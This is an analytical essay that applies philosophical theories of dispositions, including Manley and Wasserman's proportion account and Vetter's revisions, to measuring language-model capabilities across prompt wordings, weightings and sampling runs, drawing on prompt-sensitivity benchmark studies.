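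A school problem from Thakur and colleagues' paper shows how the three rules differ. The task is to find the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so the answer is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm. In one rewording, the reader is an artist whose studio contains a bookshelf display that serves as a piece of art. The same-meaning rule excludes this version because the original contains no studio or art. The same-answer rule admits it, and so does the same-request rule, since anyone who can do the sum would ignore the art and add up the thicknesses.

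Another rewording breaks the problem into a series of questions, starting with how much thinner the third book is than the second and ending with the total. The final answer is still 188 mm, so the same-answer rule admits it. The same-request rule probably excludes it, because a competent person would take it as a request for several answers and the earlier questions lay out the steps of the solution. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved the artist version but replied that it had too little information to answer the series of questions. The rewording asks for the 5 mm difference that the original states. If the measurements did not also appear elsewhere in the prompt, Phi-4's reply was correct and the language model that approved the rewording made a mistake.

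The same-request rule fits the stimulus condition best, because whether someone has been asked to solve P depends on how a competent listener would understand the words. But competent people disagree about borderline cases, and their judgements are slower and more expensive than a program's. The rule also excludes strings that people can't read but that happen to make a model multiply correctly, which testers looking for a model's best performance might want to include.

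### Prompts that contain the answer

If the answer is printed in the prompt, a model that can't multiply can copy it. Such a prompt is a mimic, as the Hater of Styrofoam is for the dish. PROP can leave it in the space. If three of 100 equally weighted prompts contain the answer and a model succeeds only on those, its success rate is 3 per cent, which is too low to suggest that it can multiply. If 60 of them contain the answer, perhaps because the tester lets the model search a website that has the solutions, the same model scores 60 per cent and a lenient tester may conclude that it can multiply.

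Not every prompt that contains its answer should be excluded. A reading test measures the ability to find the answer in a passage, so the passage should contain it. The same prompt can therefore be a mimic for one disposition and an ordinary case for another. Multiple-choice questions also contain their answers, listed among wrong ones, so a lucky guess can mimic the ability.

A tester could require the model to reach its answer by multiplying, just as Lewis required a fragile thing to break by a direct and standard process. This would solve the problem in principle, but the tester sees only the output, and a copied 151,204 looks the same as a calculated one. In practice, it is easier to keep answers out of the prompt than to find out how the model reached them.

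### Distracting context

A long irrelevant text that makes a model lose track of the question acts as a mask. If the tester treats it as Choi and Gundersen treat the packed glass, the stimulus condition requires the absence of distraction, which excludes the distracting prompts from the space. Under PROP, these prompts belong in the space, as other masked cases do.

The choice of prompts affects comparisons between models. Suppose a space has 100 equally weighted prompts, ten of which contain distracting text. One model answers all 90 clean prompts correctly and none of the distracting ones. Another correctly answers 81 of the clean prompts and nine of the distracting ones. PROP gives both models 90 per cent. If the tester excludes the distracting prompts, the first model scores 100 per cent and the second stays at 90. The tester could reasonably exclude them to learn how well the models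 multiply, or include them if the models will work with messy documents.

To exclude prompts, testers need a criterion that doesn't refer to the model's performance. If "distracting" just means that the text makes the model fail, then removing the distracting prompts removes the failures, and every model that succeeds at least once gets a perfect score. Clauses like "other things being equal" become trivial in the same way. The same text may also distract one model but not another, so excluding prompts based on their effects would give each model its own space and make their scores impossible to compare. Testers can avoid these problems by excluding prompts based on their content, for example any prompt with more than 500 irrelevant words.

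Turyn adds that a mask need not prevent the manifestation altogether. In his example, a glass would break in 50 per cent of its falls in an ordinary kitchen but in only 20 per cent if someone wrapped it in bubble wrap. The wrap is a mask even when the glass breaks inside it. On his analysis, something masks a disposition if it is present, the object would manifest the disposition less when exposed to the stimulus with it than without it (while keeping the property that underlies the disposition), and it helps cause the reduction. "Less" can mean in fewer cases or to a smaller degree, as when a wrapped glass chips instead of shattering.

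To apply this analysis, testers can put the question to the model in 200 prompts, then add the lease to each prompt and compare the success rates. If the rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the lease is a partial mask. A single trial can't show whether the lease is a mask, because the model fails in a fifth of the prompts without the lease and still succeeds in three-fifths of those with it.

Turyn's main complaint about PROP is that it doesn't separate masked cases from ordinary failures, though he grants that Manley and Wasserman weren't trying to give an account of masks. This matters for testing because a model that fails only when a prompt contains distracting text and one that fails at random can have the same proportion of successes. A user can help the first model by deleting the irrelevant text, but has no such remedy for the second. A tester who keeps masked prompts in the space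 can still show this difference by reporting the success rates with and without them.

### Many stimuli and one official template

Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that almost every ordinary disposition has many stimuli, and that no single conditional can characterise it. She sets two requirements for a conditional that could do so. It must be true, finks and masks aside, of everything that has the disposition, and every manifestation of the disposition must follow the stimulus named in its if-clause. A fragile thing may break when hit with a spoon, when a soprano sings to it or when moved to a room at another temperature. "It would break if hit with a hammer" may be true of every fragile thing, but it wrongly implies that a glass that breaks at the soprano's high note hasn't manifested its fragility. If we widen the stimulus to "being stressed", meaning any of the things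 that can break a fragile object, the conditional can be false of a fragile thing, because a vase that a hammer would break may survive a change of temperature.

According to Vetter, the problem returns even for a single kind of stimulus that comes in degrees. Suppose two vases both count as fragile, but one breaks when struck with a force of at least one newton and the other only at five or more. "It would break if struck with at least one newton" is false of the sturdier vase. "It would break if struck with at least five newtons" is true of both, but leaves out cases where the delicate vase breaks at two newtons.

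The same happens with irrelevant text. Suppose one model multiplies correctly as long as at most 2,000 words of it precede the question, and another as long as at most 10,000 do. Both can multiply. But it is false that the first model would answer correctly whenever at most 10,000 words precede the question. Lowering the limit to 2,000 words makes the claim true of both models, but then it doesn't cover the second model's correct answers after 5,000 words.

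According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vetter concludes that "no privileged subset" of stimuli settles whether a thing has the disposition. Adopting an official template is an attempt to privilege one subset. If being able to multiply meant answering correctly under that template, a correct answer to a plainly worded question would not manifest the ability, just as the soprano's glass would not manifest its fragility. If it meant answering correctly however anyone asked, very few models could multiply.

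The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers deny that dispositions have many tracks, and it warns against mistaking a change of context for another track. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, so a vet who uses it to mean poisonous to dogs is ascribing a different disposition. Likewise, multiplying for Finnish speakers might be a separate ability from multiplying for English speakers. But the context doesn't change in this way between two polite English questions that the same person might ask on the same afternoon, and an official template excludes at least one of them.

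A defender of the template can say it was meant as a useful sample of the prompts in the space, not as a definition. Engineers drop objects in standard ways because the results predict what would happen in other falls, and a template's score might likewise predict scores under other prompts. This is a fair reply, but it holds only if scores are much the same under the other prompts, which has to be measured.

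On Vetter's own view, which drops the stimulus condition, a thing is fragile if it can break easily. This view fits a model's habit of adding warnings, but it is harder to apply to its ability to multiply, because an answer is correct only in relation to a problem. "151,204" isn't a correct answer to a request for a poem, so the manifestation, answering correctly, already restricts the space to prompts that pose the problem.

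### Which variations change scores

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) describes a method that searches 320 formats of the same prompt for the highest and lowest accuracy. The difference between the two is the spread. Across 53 tasks, LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, had a median spread of 0.171, or about 17 percentage points, when given one worked example. A quarter of the tasks had spreads of at least 0.292, and the largest was 0.876. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median of 0.064 and a maximum of 0.562. The two models' results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had to score their answers by different methods. All the formats in the search were ones that a tester might plausibly have used, so the figures still show how much a benchmark score could depend on a tester's choice of format.

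Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, varied the language of the instructions instead. They took 120 tasks from 24 families, such as summarisation and sentiment analysis, with 200 examples per task. A model trained to paraphrase rewrote each instruction in 26 ways, which belonged to six groups, including changes of vocabulary, grammar and word forms. The team tested the original and the 26 paraphrases on five open models from the spring of 2024, for a total of 3.24 million combinations of prompt, example and model.

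The typical effects were small, with a median gain of 1.16 per cent and a median loss of 0.87 per cent over all the changes. Vocabulary changes brought the largest median gain, at 1.26 per cent, followed by grammar changes at 1.19 per cent. Some combinations of model and task showed much larger effects. In summarisation, changes of word form improved the score of Command R+, the largest model in the study, by 23.6 per cent and lowered those of two small models by about 16 per cent. Lengthening or shortening the prompt had no consistent effect. These results make it unlikely that one template could be neutral between models.

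Some of the rewrites would fail the same-request rule. In one example, the team replaced an instruction to determine how people feel about a text with one to determine whether the text's sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The second version worked better, but it asked about the text's content instead of readers' reactions, and it listed the permitted answers. A person given the first version might reasonably write that readers would be amused, and the scoring would count this as wrong. So part of the measured gain comes from clearer requests, and that part is evidence about the original instructions more than about the models.

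The Wording Effect applies a stricter check to newer models, though only to open ones of modest size. Thakur and colleagues took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and produced about 20 accepted rewordings per problem. They then compared the share of problems that a model solved in every wording with the share it solved in at least one. The gap averaged 74.7 percentage points across the eight models and three benchmarks. Phi-4 scored 93.4 per cent on the original wordings of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 99.2 per cent of them in at least one wording but only 38.2 per cent in all of them. Stories built around a persona, like that of the artist, were among the changes that turned the most correct answers into wrong ones.

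These extremes are not success rates in PROP's sense, and they become more extreme with more wordings. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of solving a problem in each of 20 wordings would solve it in all 20 only 54 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). The result still shows that the original wording is unusually favourable to strong models. In all twelve combinations where a model scored above 60 per cent on the original wordings, more problems went from right to wrong in at least one rewording than went from wrong to right.

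Brittlebench includes two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and sorts the prompt changes by type. The table below shows the drop in accuracy from the unchanged prompt to the worst version of each type, in percentage points averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing errors within the text | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
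|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, admitting misspelled prompts therefore matters far more than admitting paraphrases. The large models cope better than the smallest one with stray characters around the prompt, but not clearly better with typos. Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect of paraphrases. Models may really be robust to them, or a language model that writes paraphrases may standardise the question and so make it easier. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and acknowledges that its results are a lower bound. Giving it more room to reason, like giving it a calculator, would arguably make it a different system.

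Other studies of commercial models find little effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the entrance exam for American law schools with no system prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. It reports accuracies of 97 to 99 per cent for the leading models in every condition. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 performed equally well in all nine comparisons, to within two points. The small models also showed no significant differences between conditions, but their results varied too much to establish equivalence. The study did not change the questions, and a model that answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve.

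*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded the questions in a test of how models weigh protecting a subject against the consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 questions once, and two other models accepted 262 of the rewrites. Four models then showed no statistically reliable shift in behaviour. The researchers limit this conclusion to the rewrites they tested. A current model's rewrites are likely to be fluent and conventional, so a space made up of them would leave out the clumsy, hurried questions that many people type.

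At the other extreme are prompts found by searching for failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to reword factual questions so that another model would answer them wrongly, and counted a failure only if a judge found that the two questions meant the same thing. Rewordings developed against one small model also caused errors in larger models and on other sets of questions, although the larger models made fewer errors on any single rewording. Each of these prompts may well belong in the space, just as the fall onto the weak corner is one of the concrete block's possible falls. The search shows that the failures exist, but not what proportion of the space they occupy.

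## How the prompts are weighted

The share of the space that a set of prompts occupies depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Choosing weights is also a problem for falling objects, and a harder one, because an object can fall in infinitely many ways.

### Why counting fails

Suppose a mug can fall from any height between 1 and 100 metres. Two infinite sets have the same cardinality, or number of members, if their members can be paired off with none left over. The heights from 1 to 2 metres can be paired off with the heights from 2 to 100 by matching each height h in the first range with 2 + 98(h − 1) in the second, so 1.5 metres goes with 51. By this count, there are as many falls from the first range as from the second, or from the whole range. If the mug broke only in falls from above two metres, we could not tell by counting whether it breaks in most falls or in few.

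Manley and Wasserman use a line from 1 to 100 metres to show what is missing. In a passage that Vetter quotes, they say that there are in some sense fewer points between 1 and 2 metres than between 2 and 100, and that a point picked at random is far more likely to come from the longer stretch. The natural substitute for counting here is length. The short stretch is 1 metre out of 99, or about 1 per cent. A rule that assigns sizes to sets like this, so that the sizes of separate parts add up to the size of the whole, is a measure. With a measure μ, the proportion in PROP becomes:

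proportion = μ(C-cases in which x would M) / μ(all C-cases)

Height is only one way to measure the proportion of falls in which the mug breaks. Another is landing speed, which grows with the square root of the height if we ignore air resistance. Suppose the mug breaks only in falls from above 25 metres. Measured by height, the breaking falls cover 75 of the 99 metres, or 76 per cent. The square roots of the heights run from 1 to 10, and the mug breaks above 5, so measured by landing speed the breaking falls cover five-ninths of the range, or 56 per cent. If the suitable proportion is 0.6, the mug is fragile when we measure by height but not when we measure by landing speed.

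Manley and Wasserman suggest two measures that physics might supply. The first is the Liouville measure from classical mechanics, which gives a volume to each region of phase space, the set of all possible states of a system. A state consists of the position and momentum of every particle in the system, and a region's volume stays the same as the states in it evolve. The second is the objective probability that a case of a given kind occurs. According to Vetter, Manley and Wasserman remain doubtful about both.

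There is good reason to doubt that either the Liouville measure or objective probability gives suitable weights. Most of the volume of phase space belongs to disorderly states, so the Liouville measure would presumably give most of its weight to surroundings unlike any in which people drop mugs. Objective probability instead depends too much on how things actually are, so it would make the vase in the museum crate seem sturdy, as weighting by closeness does.

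### Vetter's finite subset

Vetter doesn't want her theory to be "hostage to mathematical or physical fortune", so she replaces the infinite set of relevant cases with a finite subset that has the greatest variation in external circumstances, or at least in those that causally affect the manifestation. She then calculates the proportion of cases in this subset in which the manifestation occurs.

In Vetter's example, Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her, even slightly, and at no other time. Betty sometimes gets angry when someone shouts at her, stares at her or politely tells her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. The two might get angry in roughly the same proportion of cases, but Vetter thinks we would call Betty more irascible because many more kinds of circumstance anger her. Vetter adds that a warning about Betty would be more significant, since the situations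 that anger Ann are easier to avoid.

Invented figures show how the subset is supposed to give this result. In a set of 100 cases, 40 involve shouting, 20 staring, 20 waiting, 10 a missing dessert and 10 nothing annoying. Ann gets angry only in the 40 shouting cases. Betty gets angry in half the cases of each annoying kind, or 45 in total. A more varied set of 100 would have 20 cases of each kind, since 40 episodes of shouting add little variety. In that set, Ann gets angry in 20 cases and Betty in 40.

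This works because so many of the original cases involved shouting. If the cases had already been evenly spread, and Betty got angry in a quarter of the cases of each annoying kind, both women would score 20 out of 100 and the subset would leave their scores equal. But Betty would still have four kinds of trigger and Ann only one. So the intuition in the example seems to be partly about the number of kinds, which a proportion of cases doesn't always reflect.

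There may also be several equally varied subsets. Vetter replies, quoting Manley and Wasserman, that because some vagueness in talk of dispositions is acceptable, "we would hardly need a single canonical measure". She asks only that the candidate subsets give roughly the same results wherever we have firm intuitions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that comparing dispositions on PROP requires a non-arbitrary standard for the sizes of infinite sets, and that people who use words like "fragile" would need access to that standard. But a child knows that a wine glass is more fragile than a brick without having heard of phase space. The entry adds that Vetter's account inherits many of the disadvantages of Manley and Wasserman's.

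The child can make this judgement without a standard, however. The glass would break in practically every case in which the brick would, and in many others. The glass is therefore more fragile on any measure that gives those other cases substantial weight. People can agree about glasses and bricks without agreeing on a measure, because the choice of measure matters only when each of two things breaks in cases that the other survives. Speakers also hesitate over these comparisons, such as one between a glass that is weak against falls and another that is weak against twisting. The objection is stronger against PROP as an account of exact degrees, because nobody could report an exact degree without choosing a measure.

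### A finite space of prompts

Prompts are easier to count. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input, so the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, strings of exactly 20 tokens.

Giving each string the same weight would avoid the problem of cardinality but produce a useless result. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens would make sense at each of the 20 positions. Then there would be 10^60 sensible strings, or one in every 10^40. The success rate over all strings would almost entirely reflect how the model responds to gibberish.

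Counting only prompts that a competent person would read as the same request excludes the gibberish, but weighting those prompts equally still favors long ones. There are 100,000 times as many strings of 21 tokens as of 20, and the number of readable texts also grows enormously with length. If the tester allows unrelated text before the question, prompts with a long preamble vastly outnumber those without one, so "What is 412 × 367?" on its own would get almost none of the total weight.

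So a tester has to choose weights here too. If prompt i has weight w_i, the weights sum to 1, and s_i is 1 when the model succeeds on prompt i and 0 when it fails, then:

success rate = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n

Testers sort prompts into groups, measure the success rate in each group and weight the groups. Suppose two models answer the same questions in four groups of prompts. The table shows each model's success rate, with one set of equal weights and another based on how often a company's customers send each kind of prompt.

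| Prompt group | Model A | Model B | Equal weights | Weights by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Question inside a long email | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Terse and misspelt | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Not in English | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Overall success rate, model A** | | | 0.65 | 0.8525 |
| **Overall success rate, model B** | | | 0.725 | 0.77 |

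Model B is ahead when the groups are weighted equally, and model A is ahead when they are weighted by use. Neither model is better in every group, so their ranking depends on the weights. A leads by 0.15 in the plain and email groups, and B leads by 0.30 in the other two. A is therefore ahead overall exactly when the plain and email groups together have more than two-thirds of the weight. They have half the weight when the groups are weighted equally and 85 per cent when the groups are weighted by use.

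This gives some support to the tolerance of vagueness that Manley and Wasserman recommend. A buyer who wants to know which model is better only has to decide whether those two groups make up more than two-thirds of what matters. A buyer who wants to know *how* good model A is needs much more precise weights, since its success rate can range from 0.35 to 0.95 depending on them, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for model B.

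### Equal weight per template

The simplest practical method is to write several templates, find a model's success rate with each and take the average. If the tester writes one template for each of the four groups, this gives the equal-weights column of the table. The average measures how well a model does over the tester's list, and no single template can distort it much if the list is long.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued for this kind of testing when most benchmarks used one template per task. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 templates for 25 tasks from two benchmarks, and human checkers found 90 per cent of the templates correct for one benchmark and 84 per cent for the other. The team then tested up to 16 open models on each task. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one template and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at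 least one pair of templates ranked the models in mostly opposite orders.

An average over many templates is more stable than the score on any one of them, but it depends on which templates are on the list. Suppose the tester of models A and B decides that "plain question" is too broad and writes five plain templates, beginning "What is", "Calculate", "Work out", "How much is" and "Please find". If each model scores the same on all five, A now averages (5 × 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.35) / 8 = 0.80 and B averages 0.7625. The order has reversed, though neither the models nor their answers have changed. The plain and email templates now make up six of the eight, more than two-thirds.

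The reversal resembles the mug's change from 76 to 56 per cent. In both cases the weights were equal, and the result depended on what they were assigned to. This is a familiar problem with the principle of indifference in probability theory, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answers change depending on how the possibilities are divided up.

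Near-duplicates have the same effect when a program writes the templates. One task that Mizrahi and colleagues used asks for a word without a certain letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 0.28 on average and raised that of a larger version by 0.46. Every extra template with "lacks" in it would therefore favour the larger version. However, removing the incorrect templates hardly affected the rankings, which suggests that a few stray templates in a long list do little harm as long as they don't all favour the same model.

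### Frequency in actual use

Weighting by use gives each prompt the share it has among the requests people send. A company usually wants to know how many of its customers' requests the model will get right, and this weighting gives an estimate. In the example, model A would answer about 853 of every 1,000 requests correctly and model B 770.

Small groups of users hardly affect the total score. Model A fails 65 per cent of the time when the question isn't in English, but these questions have only 5 per cent of the weight, so answering them all correctly would add only about three percentage points. Its overall score of 0.8525 is accurate for the average request but badly misleading for a customer who writes in Finnish.

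The weights can also change in response to the model. Customers who find that terse questions fail will start writing them out in full. If all of them did, the plain group's weight would rise to 0.70, the terse group's would fall to zero, and model A's success rate would rise from 0.8525 to 0.9075 without any change in the model.

Weighting prompts by use is hard to reconcile with the idea that a capability belongs to the model. Vetter requires as much variation as possible in external circumstances because the proportion of cases in which a vase breaks shouldn't depend on factors outside the vase. Weighting by use makes a model's score depend on such factors, since the score changes when the model moves to a company with different customers. A defender can reply that the weights come from one fixed population, such as everyone who asks arithmetic questions in a given year. The score would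 then be the same whoever deploys the model, but the tester would need to know how that whole population writes.

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) say in *Say It Another Way* that privacy limits access to user data and makes representative samples hard to obtain. Companies that run chat services have their own logs, but outsiders usually can't recompute the weights to check a published success rate.

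### Paraphrases written by a model

Testers who have no user data often ask a language model to rewrite each question several times, and they give each rewrite equal weight. A wording's total weight then depends on how often the model produces it, and a wording it never produces gets none. The resulting score measures how well the tested model answers questions phrased the way the rewriting model tends to phrase them.

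These habits may favour some of the tested models. Suppose a rewriting model produces plain questions 90 per cent of the time and questions inside emails 10 per cent of the time, always in correct English. Model A would then score 0.945 and model B 0.795, because the rewrites would leave out both groups in which B is better. More rewrites wouldn't help, since they would have the same gaps.

Chataigner and colleagues argue that unrestricted paraphrases differ from what users write, and they propose a more controlled method called AUGMENT. Language models still write the paraphrases, but they follow rules based on linguistic studies of how people vary their language. The team tried five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each generated up to five versions of a sentence.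 Automatic filters then checked whether each version followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded like something a person would write.

The researchers tested the controlled and unrestricted paraphrases on nine open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. On average, the two kinds of paraphrase had similar small effects. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.76 per cent of its original value on BBQ or 3.81 per cent on MMLU.

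The effects were larger when the team separated the kinds of paraphrase. Falcon-7B-Instruct gained about 2 per cent on MMLU over all the controlled paraphrases but 6 per cent with synonyms alone. On BBQ, Llama-3-8B's score hardly changed overall, but it rose 1.92 per cent with the formal style and fell 1.6 per cent with synonyms. Gemma3-12B, the strongest of the nine models, lost nearly 12 per cent on abstract algebra when questions changed between active and passive voice. On global facts, it gained 2.44 per cent with unrestricted paraphrasing and lost 4.44 per cent with the formal style. These subjects have only about a hundred questions each, so a few changed answers could explain much of the difference. The effects on whole benchmarks are firmer evidence that changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

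The combined score in this study also weights its five kinds equally, so African American English has a fifth of the weight, whatever share of users write in it. When no version of a sentence passed the filters, the team used the original, which distorts the weights further and pulls the measured effects towards zero. The filters matched human judgements poorly for changes between active and passive, and none of the three annotators was an expert in African American English. The rates for the separate kinds are therefore more informative than the combined score, though the rates for the less reliable kinds are uncertain.

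### Maximal variation

Vetter's finite subset suggests another method, listing the features of a prompt that might affect the answer and including every combination of them. A tester might use four languages, three lengths, clean or careless spelling, and three positions for the question within the text, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 kinds of prompt. With one prompt of each kind, the success rate measures how broad the capability is. Just as Betty's temper is harder to avoid than Ann's, a model that fails on many scattered kinds of prompt is harder to work around than one that fails only on prompts in Finnish.

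The method gives rare combinations of features as much weight as common ones, so a long Finnish email with careless spelling counts as much as a short English question. This is deliberate, since the aim is to describe the model rather than how customers use it, but it makes the result a poor basis for predicting customer complaints. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of features, and ten features with two values each already make 1,024 combinations.

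The result still depends on how the tester divides the prompts into groups. If language is one of the features, the tester has to decide how many languages to include. Suppose the tester of models A and B splits the non-English group into five languages, keeps the other three groups whole, and finds that each model has the same success rate in every language as it had in the whole non-English group. Model A's average falls to 0.50 and model B's to 0.6875. B now leads by much more than it did with four groups, whereas splitting the plain group into five put A ahead.

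Vetter's restriction to circumstances that affect the manifestation helps a little. The five plain templates might count as one kind if the difference between "Calculate" and "Work out" has no effect on the answers. But the difference might affect one model and not another, just as "lacks" and "excludes" had opposite effects on the two Flan-T5 models. If each model's subset included only the features that affect that model, the tester would be comparing results from different tests. The test would be the same for all the models if it included every feature that affects any of them, but then adding a model to the comparison might change every model's score.

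### When the weights matter

If a model does equally well in every group, all weightings give the same result. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models do almost equally well across templates, and that much of the variation in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates written by GPT-4o. A common automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. When the models wrote out their answers and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to about 0.005.

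Rankings also became more consistent across templates. The team measured how well the rankings under each pair of templates agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the four open models, average agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Adding three commercial models raised agreement on GPQA Diamond to 0.90, though a mixture of weak and strong models is easier to rank consistently. The choice of templates can therefore still affect how similar models rank on hard questions.

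Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers. Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 52 per cent of the GPQA questions. Changing the template changed which questions it got wrong, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average. That average is reliable for a company but not for a person asking a single question.

A model wrote all the templates in this study, and none of them changed the question, so they cover few of the differences between the groups in the example. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, typos reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy far more than paraphrases did. For capable models, then, how much weight to give prompts with typos may matter much more than how to weight fluent templates against each other.

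### Weights for a purpose

Mizrahi and colleagues don't look for one correct weighting. They propose three scores for different users. A developer who will put every customer's text into the same fixed template should use a model's *maximum*, its success rate with the best template, and confirm that template on fresh questions. A company that releases a new model should report the *average* over all the templates. Someone choosing a model for a platform with many applications, where users can see and change the prompts, should use a combined score:

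combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

The term in brackets falls as the gap between the best and average templates grows. On a task about rhyming words, two older open models, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B, shared the highest maximum, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores are 0.32 and 0.30. If the four groups in our example are four templates, model A has a maximum of 0.95 and a combined score of 0.665, while model B has a maximum of 0.80 and a combined score of 0.74. Model A is the better choice for a fixed application with a plain template, and model B is better for a platform where people type whatever they like.

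Only the average fits PROP without difficulty. The maximum puts all the weight on one template, which may differ between models, so it is closer to Harding and Sharadin's requirement that a model succeed under some background conditions. In general, no weighting of the cases produces the combined score, so that score can help in choosing a model but is not a proportion.

PROP can accommodate these differences of purpose, as it did for the campers and the people with stone floors. But a leaderboard has no particular customers, and readers with different purposes will all rely on the same single-number ranking. If testers published the success rate for each group and explained how they chose the groups, those readers could apply their own weights.

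## Whether a case is a wording or a single run

The formula for the success rate gives each prompt a value of 1 or 0, but a model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same prompt correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. A run is one occasion on which the model receives a prompt and writes an answer. Suppose the model answers "What is 412 × 367?" correctly in seven runs out of ten. If the wording is the case, a tester has to decide whether seven out of ten counts as success. If each run is a case, every case has a definite outcome, and the ten runs contribute seven successes and three failures. The same choice arises for glasses, because Manley and Wasserman left it partly open how finely to divide the C-cases.

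### Types of event and centred worlds

In 2008, Manley and Wasserman introduced C-cases by example. The if-clause of a precise conditional, such as the one about a fall from one metre onto a surface with a hardness of 90A, describes one C-case. Vetter points out that this is most naturally read as a type of event, which can recur, since many falls in many possible worlds fit the description. In 2007, however, Manley and Wasserman had described cases as, roughly, "centred worlds". A centred world is a possible world together with an object and a stretch of time in it, such as this glass during this particular fall. But they allowed a case to leave out facts that make no causal difference to the manifestation.

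The difference doesn't matter if the description settles everything that affects the outcome. Vetter therefore imagines an object that, in every kind of fall, has a 99 per cent chance of breaking and a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Ordinary plates may be a little like this. The philosopher John Hawthorne notes that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the particles of a falling plate have a tiny chance of flying off sideways.

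The object has a 1 per cent chance of surviving any fall, so it survives in some of the closest worlds where it falls in a given way. That makes "if the object fell in this way, it would break" false, and the same reasoning applies to every other kind of fall. The proportion of true conditionals is therefore zero, and PROP implies that the object isn't fragile, although it would break in about 99 falls out of 100. The crystal glass with one harmless kind of fall caused no such problem, because all its survivals belong to a single case, whereas the chancy object's survivals occur in every case.

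Vetter concludes that PROP applies the idea of a proportion only halfway. It requires the conditional to be true in a suitable proportion of cases, but within each case the conditional is still true only if the object breaks in every world. She proposes making each case a single centred world. A world includes everything that happens before and after the fall, so even a chance event has a definite outcome in it. If the worlds are distributed in line with the chances, the object breaks in about 99 per cent of cases and counts as fragile.

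This makes the conditionals very strange, and it is hard to see how they could guide action, since nobody carrying a vase upstairs thinks about if-clauses that describe an entire world. Vetter replies that people can still rely on the coarser conditionals. If objects like hers are fairly rare, a thing that breaks in a suitable proportion of centred worlds will usually satisfy a suitable proportion of the coarser conditionals too. If chance is so common that all the coarser conditionals are false, then almost everything people believe about what would happen is false, and the error isn't specific to dispositions. This seems right about action. But a conditional whose if-clause already includes the breaking is trivial, so her version of PROP amounts to little more than the claim that the thing breaks in a suitable proportion of the worlds where it falls.

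### Two readings of "would probably"

To handle chancy laws, Manley and Wasserman suggested replacing "would" with "would probably". They added that this isn't enough to measure *degrees* of fragility, because a case in which a thing would very probably break should count for more than one in which it is only moderately likely to break.

Vetter distinguishes two readings of the new conditional. On the first, "probably" belongs to the main clause, and the conditional means that if the object fell in this way, it would have a high probability of breaking. On the second, "probably" weakens the conditional itself, which then means that the object breaks in many, but not necessarily all, of the closest worlds where it falls in this way. The chancy object is fragile on either reading.

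Both readings also require two thresholds. On one, an object is fragile if, in many kinds of fall, it has a high probability of breaking. On the other, it is fragile if, in many kinds of fall, it breaks in many worlds. The context has to settle how many kinds of fall are enough and, separately, what counts as a high probability or as many worlds, and the two thresholds may differ. Vetter's version applies "a suitable proportion" only once. She argues that the simpler account is preferable, other things being equal, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants the second threshold. They could meet it by showing that the extra structure has "explanatory benefits", but she finds no such argument in Manley and Wasserman's paper.

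Two thresholds can also give odd results. Suppose both are one half. One object has a 51 per cent chance of breaking in each of 51 out of 100 equally weighted kinds of fall and never breaks in the other 49. Another has a 49 per cent chance of breaking in each of the 100. The first counts as fragile although it breaks in only 26 per cent of falls (0.51 × 0.51), and the second doesn't although it breaks in 49 per cent.

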